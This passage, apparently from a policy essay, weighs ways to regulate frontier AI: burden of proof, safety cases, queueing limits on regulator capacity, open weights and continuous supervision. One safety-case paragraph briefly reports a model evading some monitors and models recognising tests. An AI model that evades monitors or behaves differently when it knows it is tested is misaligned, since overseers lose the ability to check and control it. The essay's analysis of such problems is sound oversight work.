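| Highest | 1 in 50 | $200 billion | Refuse |

The ordinary average is the natural choice if the regulator thinks each expert is equally likely to be right. It gives the pessimists great influence. The regulator would refuse the project if it thought there was more than about a 10% chance that the highest estimate, rather than the lowest, was correct. The geometric mean, which some forecasters use to combine estimates that differ by large factors, gives more weight to the optimists, but neither method adds evidence about the model.

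Ordering another test, the usual response to this kind of doubt, helps only if the test can show which experts are right. Without such a test, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. If the developer has to prove that the benefits are greater, the model is rejected because the developer cannot rule out the 1-in-50 estimate. The model is approved if the government has to prove that the risks are greater, since it cannot rule out the 1-in-10,000 estimate. The next model would get the same answer for the same reason, so a system meant to judge each case would become a general ban or a general permission.

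Carpenter and Ezell say that anyone who considers the worst possible outcome should also consider how people would respond to it. Including that response might lower the estimate of harm, though it adds another number that experts can dispute.

### Safety cases and fixed limits

A safety case puts the burden on the developer but makes it more specific. The developer has to set out an argument, with evidence for each step, that regulators can challenge at its weakest point. It doesn't have to find one number for the chance of disaster. Britain has required operators of offshore oil platforms to produce safety cases since the 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

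A developer could argue in one of three broad ways that a frontier model would not cause a catastrophe. The simplest argument is that the model lacks the ability. OpenAI could not easily make this argument about cyberattacks for GPT-6.2, because it rates both GPT-6.2 models "Critical" for cyber ability, the highest level in its safety policy. The developer could instead argue that its controls would stop a dangerous action, but GPT-6.2 Astra's success at evading some monitors weakens that argument. Finally, it could argue that the model would not attempt the action, but a model's ability to recognize tests weakens the evidence for that.

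A good safety case may still be possible, because a developer could combine several imperfect arguments, as engineers combine imperfect barriers. But the barriers' failure rates multiply only if they fail independently. Two safeguards that each fail once in 100 attacks fail together once in 10,000 if their failures are unrelated, but perhaps once in 100 if the same trick defeats both.

Under a fixed risk limit, the regulator might refuse any project with more than a 1-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe, whatever its benefits. This avoids arguments about benefits and holds all developers to the same standard, but the regulator still has to estimate the chance of catastrophe. Nuclear engineers can estimate how often a reactor core will be damaged because they have failure records for pumps, valves and power supplies, but AI developers have no comparable records for loss of control.

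A limit on something observable is easier to enforce than a limit on the probability of catastrophe. ARI would require each developer's safety framework to state the test result or behaviour at which the company must respond. For example, if a model could complete a certain kind of attack without help, the developer might have to restrict access until it had a stronger filter. A regulator can check whether the model passed that point without anyone having to agree on how likely a catastrophe is. People would still disagree about how much ability is too much, but officials can settle that once, in public, instead of reopening it for each applicant.

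### Six months in the queue

A regulator also needs to decide before its evidence goes out of date. The standard formula for a single queue is

Average time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

Capacity is the number of reviews the regulator can finish in a year, and arrivals is the number of applications it receives in a year. The answer is in years and includes the time spent on the review. The executive order of June 2026 allows the government up to 30 days with a model before trusted partners receive it. A team that reviewed one model at a time and took a month on average could decide 12 applications a year.

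| Applications a year | Share of capacity used | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 2 months |
| 10 | 83% | 6 months |
| 11 | 92% | 12 months |
| 12 or more | 100% or more | The backlog keeps growing |

The wait rises steeply because a busy team can't catch up after a slow review or several applications arriving at once. Going from ten applications a year to 11 adds only 10% to the work but doubles the average time. If the team could finish 14 reviews a year instead of 12, the average time with 11 applications would fall from a year to four months. Keeping some spare capacity at the regulator therefore saves applicants a lot of time, though it may look wasteful.

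The formula assumes that applications arrive at random and that review lengths vary widely. If every review took exactly one month, then at ten applications a year each would take about three and a half months instead of six. If competitors applied within the same few weeks, as they tend to when they race to match each other, the wait would be longer.

The number of approvals needed depends heavily on what counts as a new model, as OpenAI's releases show. From the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) on 26 June to the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, OpenAI published safety documents for seven new or changed groups of models, counting the preview and full launch of GPT-5.6 as one. That is one every 24 days, or about 15 a year. If each counted as a new model, OpenAI alone would exceed the capacity of a team that can review 12 a year.

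If the regulator reviewed only the most capable model in each generation, OpenAI would have submitted three in the same period (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra), or about five a year. Two companies at that pace would submit ten models a year and wait six months for each decision, by which time each company would have two newer models ready. With a third company, the total would be 15 a year and the queue would never clear.

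The dangers change as fast as the products. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, rated the model's cyber ability "High". By November the company was releasing models rated "Critical", the next level up. A regulator that took six months to decide on a July application would be judging a model that no longer posed the main danger.

### Who would do the reviews

America's CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute, the two most experienced government testers, both examined frontier models in 2026. OpenAI included the UK institute's findings in the Astra system card. But testing part of a model and advising its developer takes less work than deciding whether the model may be released and defending that decision in court. Neither body appears to have published how many full reviews its staff could complete in a year, so the formula can't include their actual capacity.

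Close oversight can require a large staff. Carpenter and Ezell cite official figures showing that American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. A frontier AI regulator would need far fewer people because it would oversee far fewer companies. But it would need people those companies also want to hire, and Lorica doubts that governments can recruit enough of them.

ARI thinks the government can keep enough specialists to understand frontier models, but probably not enough to examine every developer continuously as the number of models and uses grows. It would start with government examiners and bring in private ones only if a good market for them developed. In that case, the government and a private firm chosen by the developer would both examine the developer at first. Later, two private firms would do so, one chosen by the developer and the other by the government.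 If the two results differed much, officials would investigate.

Comparing two examinations would also give the regulator a regular measure of consistency, which research ethics boards have mostly lacked. But private examiners bring back the problem of who pays. Lorica points to the credit rating agencies, which took fees from banks and gave high grades to many bad mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. ARI proposes sending all fees through a fund run by the regulator and limiting the share of its income that an examiner can earn from one developer. That limit would be hard to meet in an industry with so few customers, so ARI would adjust it to the size of the market.

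### Cheaper training, open weights and foreign developers

Approval works best when few companies can make the product. High costs still keep the number small at the frontier, but better algorithms reduce the cost of reaching a given level of ability. Suppose a training run costs $1 billion today and the cost of matching it halves every year. Matching it would cost $62.5 million after four years. ARI would cover developers that have trained a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year, so a newcomer could match today's model by then without being covered. ARI would have the regulator review the computing threshold regularly, but lowering it would cover more companies and lengthen the queue.

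Open-weight models create a different difficulty. A regulator can require a company to keep a filter on its own service and can withdraw approval if the filter fails. But once anyone can download a model's parameters, users can remove its safeguards, and withdrawing approval doesn't retrieve the copies. The regulator therefore has only one chance to decide, before release, and has to rely on the unreliable tests available at the time.

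An approval requirement has no effect if the developer is abroad and ignores it. Castro, of the think tank Center for Data Innovation, argues in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* that American approval would burden American companies while people everywhere, including criminals, downloaded foreign models. Castro compares this with attempts to restrict encryption.

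This objection is good against a permanent ban on some ability, but weaker against a short delay. If an American model can find thousands of software flaws and a foreign one will match it in six months, an approval requirement could give hospitals and power companies those six months to repair their systems. The delay is less useful if the foreign model will catch up sooner. A regulator should become more willing to approve a model once something similar is freely available, because releasing it adds less harm.

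Strict national rules don't always drive an industry elsewhere. Carpenter and Ezell note that European drug regulation used to be looser than American regulation and later moved towards it. But drug companies had a strong reason to meet American standards, because they wanted to sell there. A foreign developer that gives its model away has less to lose if American regulators refuse approval. Carpenter and Ezell think common international standards would probably matter far more for AI than for medicine, because the risks from AI models could spread easily.

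### Watching the company continuously

Bank regulators can read a bank's internal documents, question its staff and order changes when they see a problem. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes similar supervision for AI. Developers would have to accept it before training a model above a certain size. Supervisors would attend internal meetings, monitor how companies use their own models and begin with informal advice. If they found a serious danger, they could delay a release or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence.

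Supervision deals well with several of the problems above. An examiner who visits throughout the year doesn't have to decide whether each update is a new product, and may learn about an internal incident before anyone prepares an application. Examiners also do much of the work before a release, so the developer waits less. Wills would still have supervisors make case-by-case decisions about the riskiest releases, and they would know more when making them.

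Supervision's main weakness is that it depends on people using broad discretion well while working closely with companies that could pay them much more. Wills lists excessive deference and arbitrary decisions among the dangers. Finding a problem also doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix it. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved warnings from Federal Reserve supervisors when it collapsed in 2023.

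Ball and Ramakrishnan would also regulate companies instead of models, but their main concern is whom the law should cover. As an example, they suggest covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on frontier AI research. A company's budget is easier to measure than a model's danger and changes more slowly. A law that regulates companies could cover risks that no model review would catch, such as a stolen algorithm, a disloyal employee or two models that are dangerous only in combination.

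They explain the difference by comparing drugs with banking. Once a drug has left the factory, its maker's later actions rarely make it more dangerous, but a bank can make a safe product risky overnight by mismanaging its other business. A frontier model that a developer runs on its own computers is more like the bank's product, because its safety depends on filters, monitoring and security that the company must maintain every day. An open-weight model is more like the drug, since the developer has little control over it after release.

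The main weakness of a spending threshold is that it misses a company that builds a dangerous model cheaply, and falling costs make this more likely each year. Ball and Ramakrishnan also leave open what the covered companies may do, so their approach could be combined with anything from simple reporting to a veto over releases.

Castro prefers voluntary testing without a government veto. Developers would give CAISI access to their models, and Congress would pay for more testing and better cyber defences. The strongest argument for this approach is speed. Castro notes that safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years, while AI developers work on a timescale of months. Companies may also share more with testers who can't block their products, and a government that can't refuse a release has less power to punish a developer over a political dispute.

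Most major developers already took part in voluntary testing, so the approach is practical. But the companies that most need testing may be the ones that decline it, and Castro recognises that what happens after the government gets access matters more. If CAISI found that a model could help an amateur start a pandemic, it could warn the developer and suggest better safeguards, but without some other legal power, the government could not stop the company from releasing the model.
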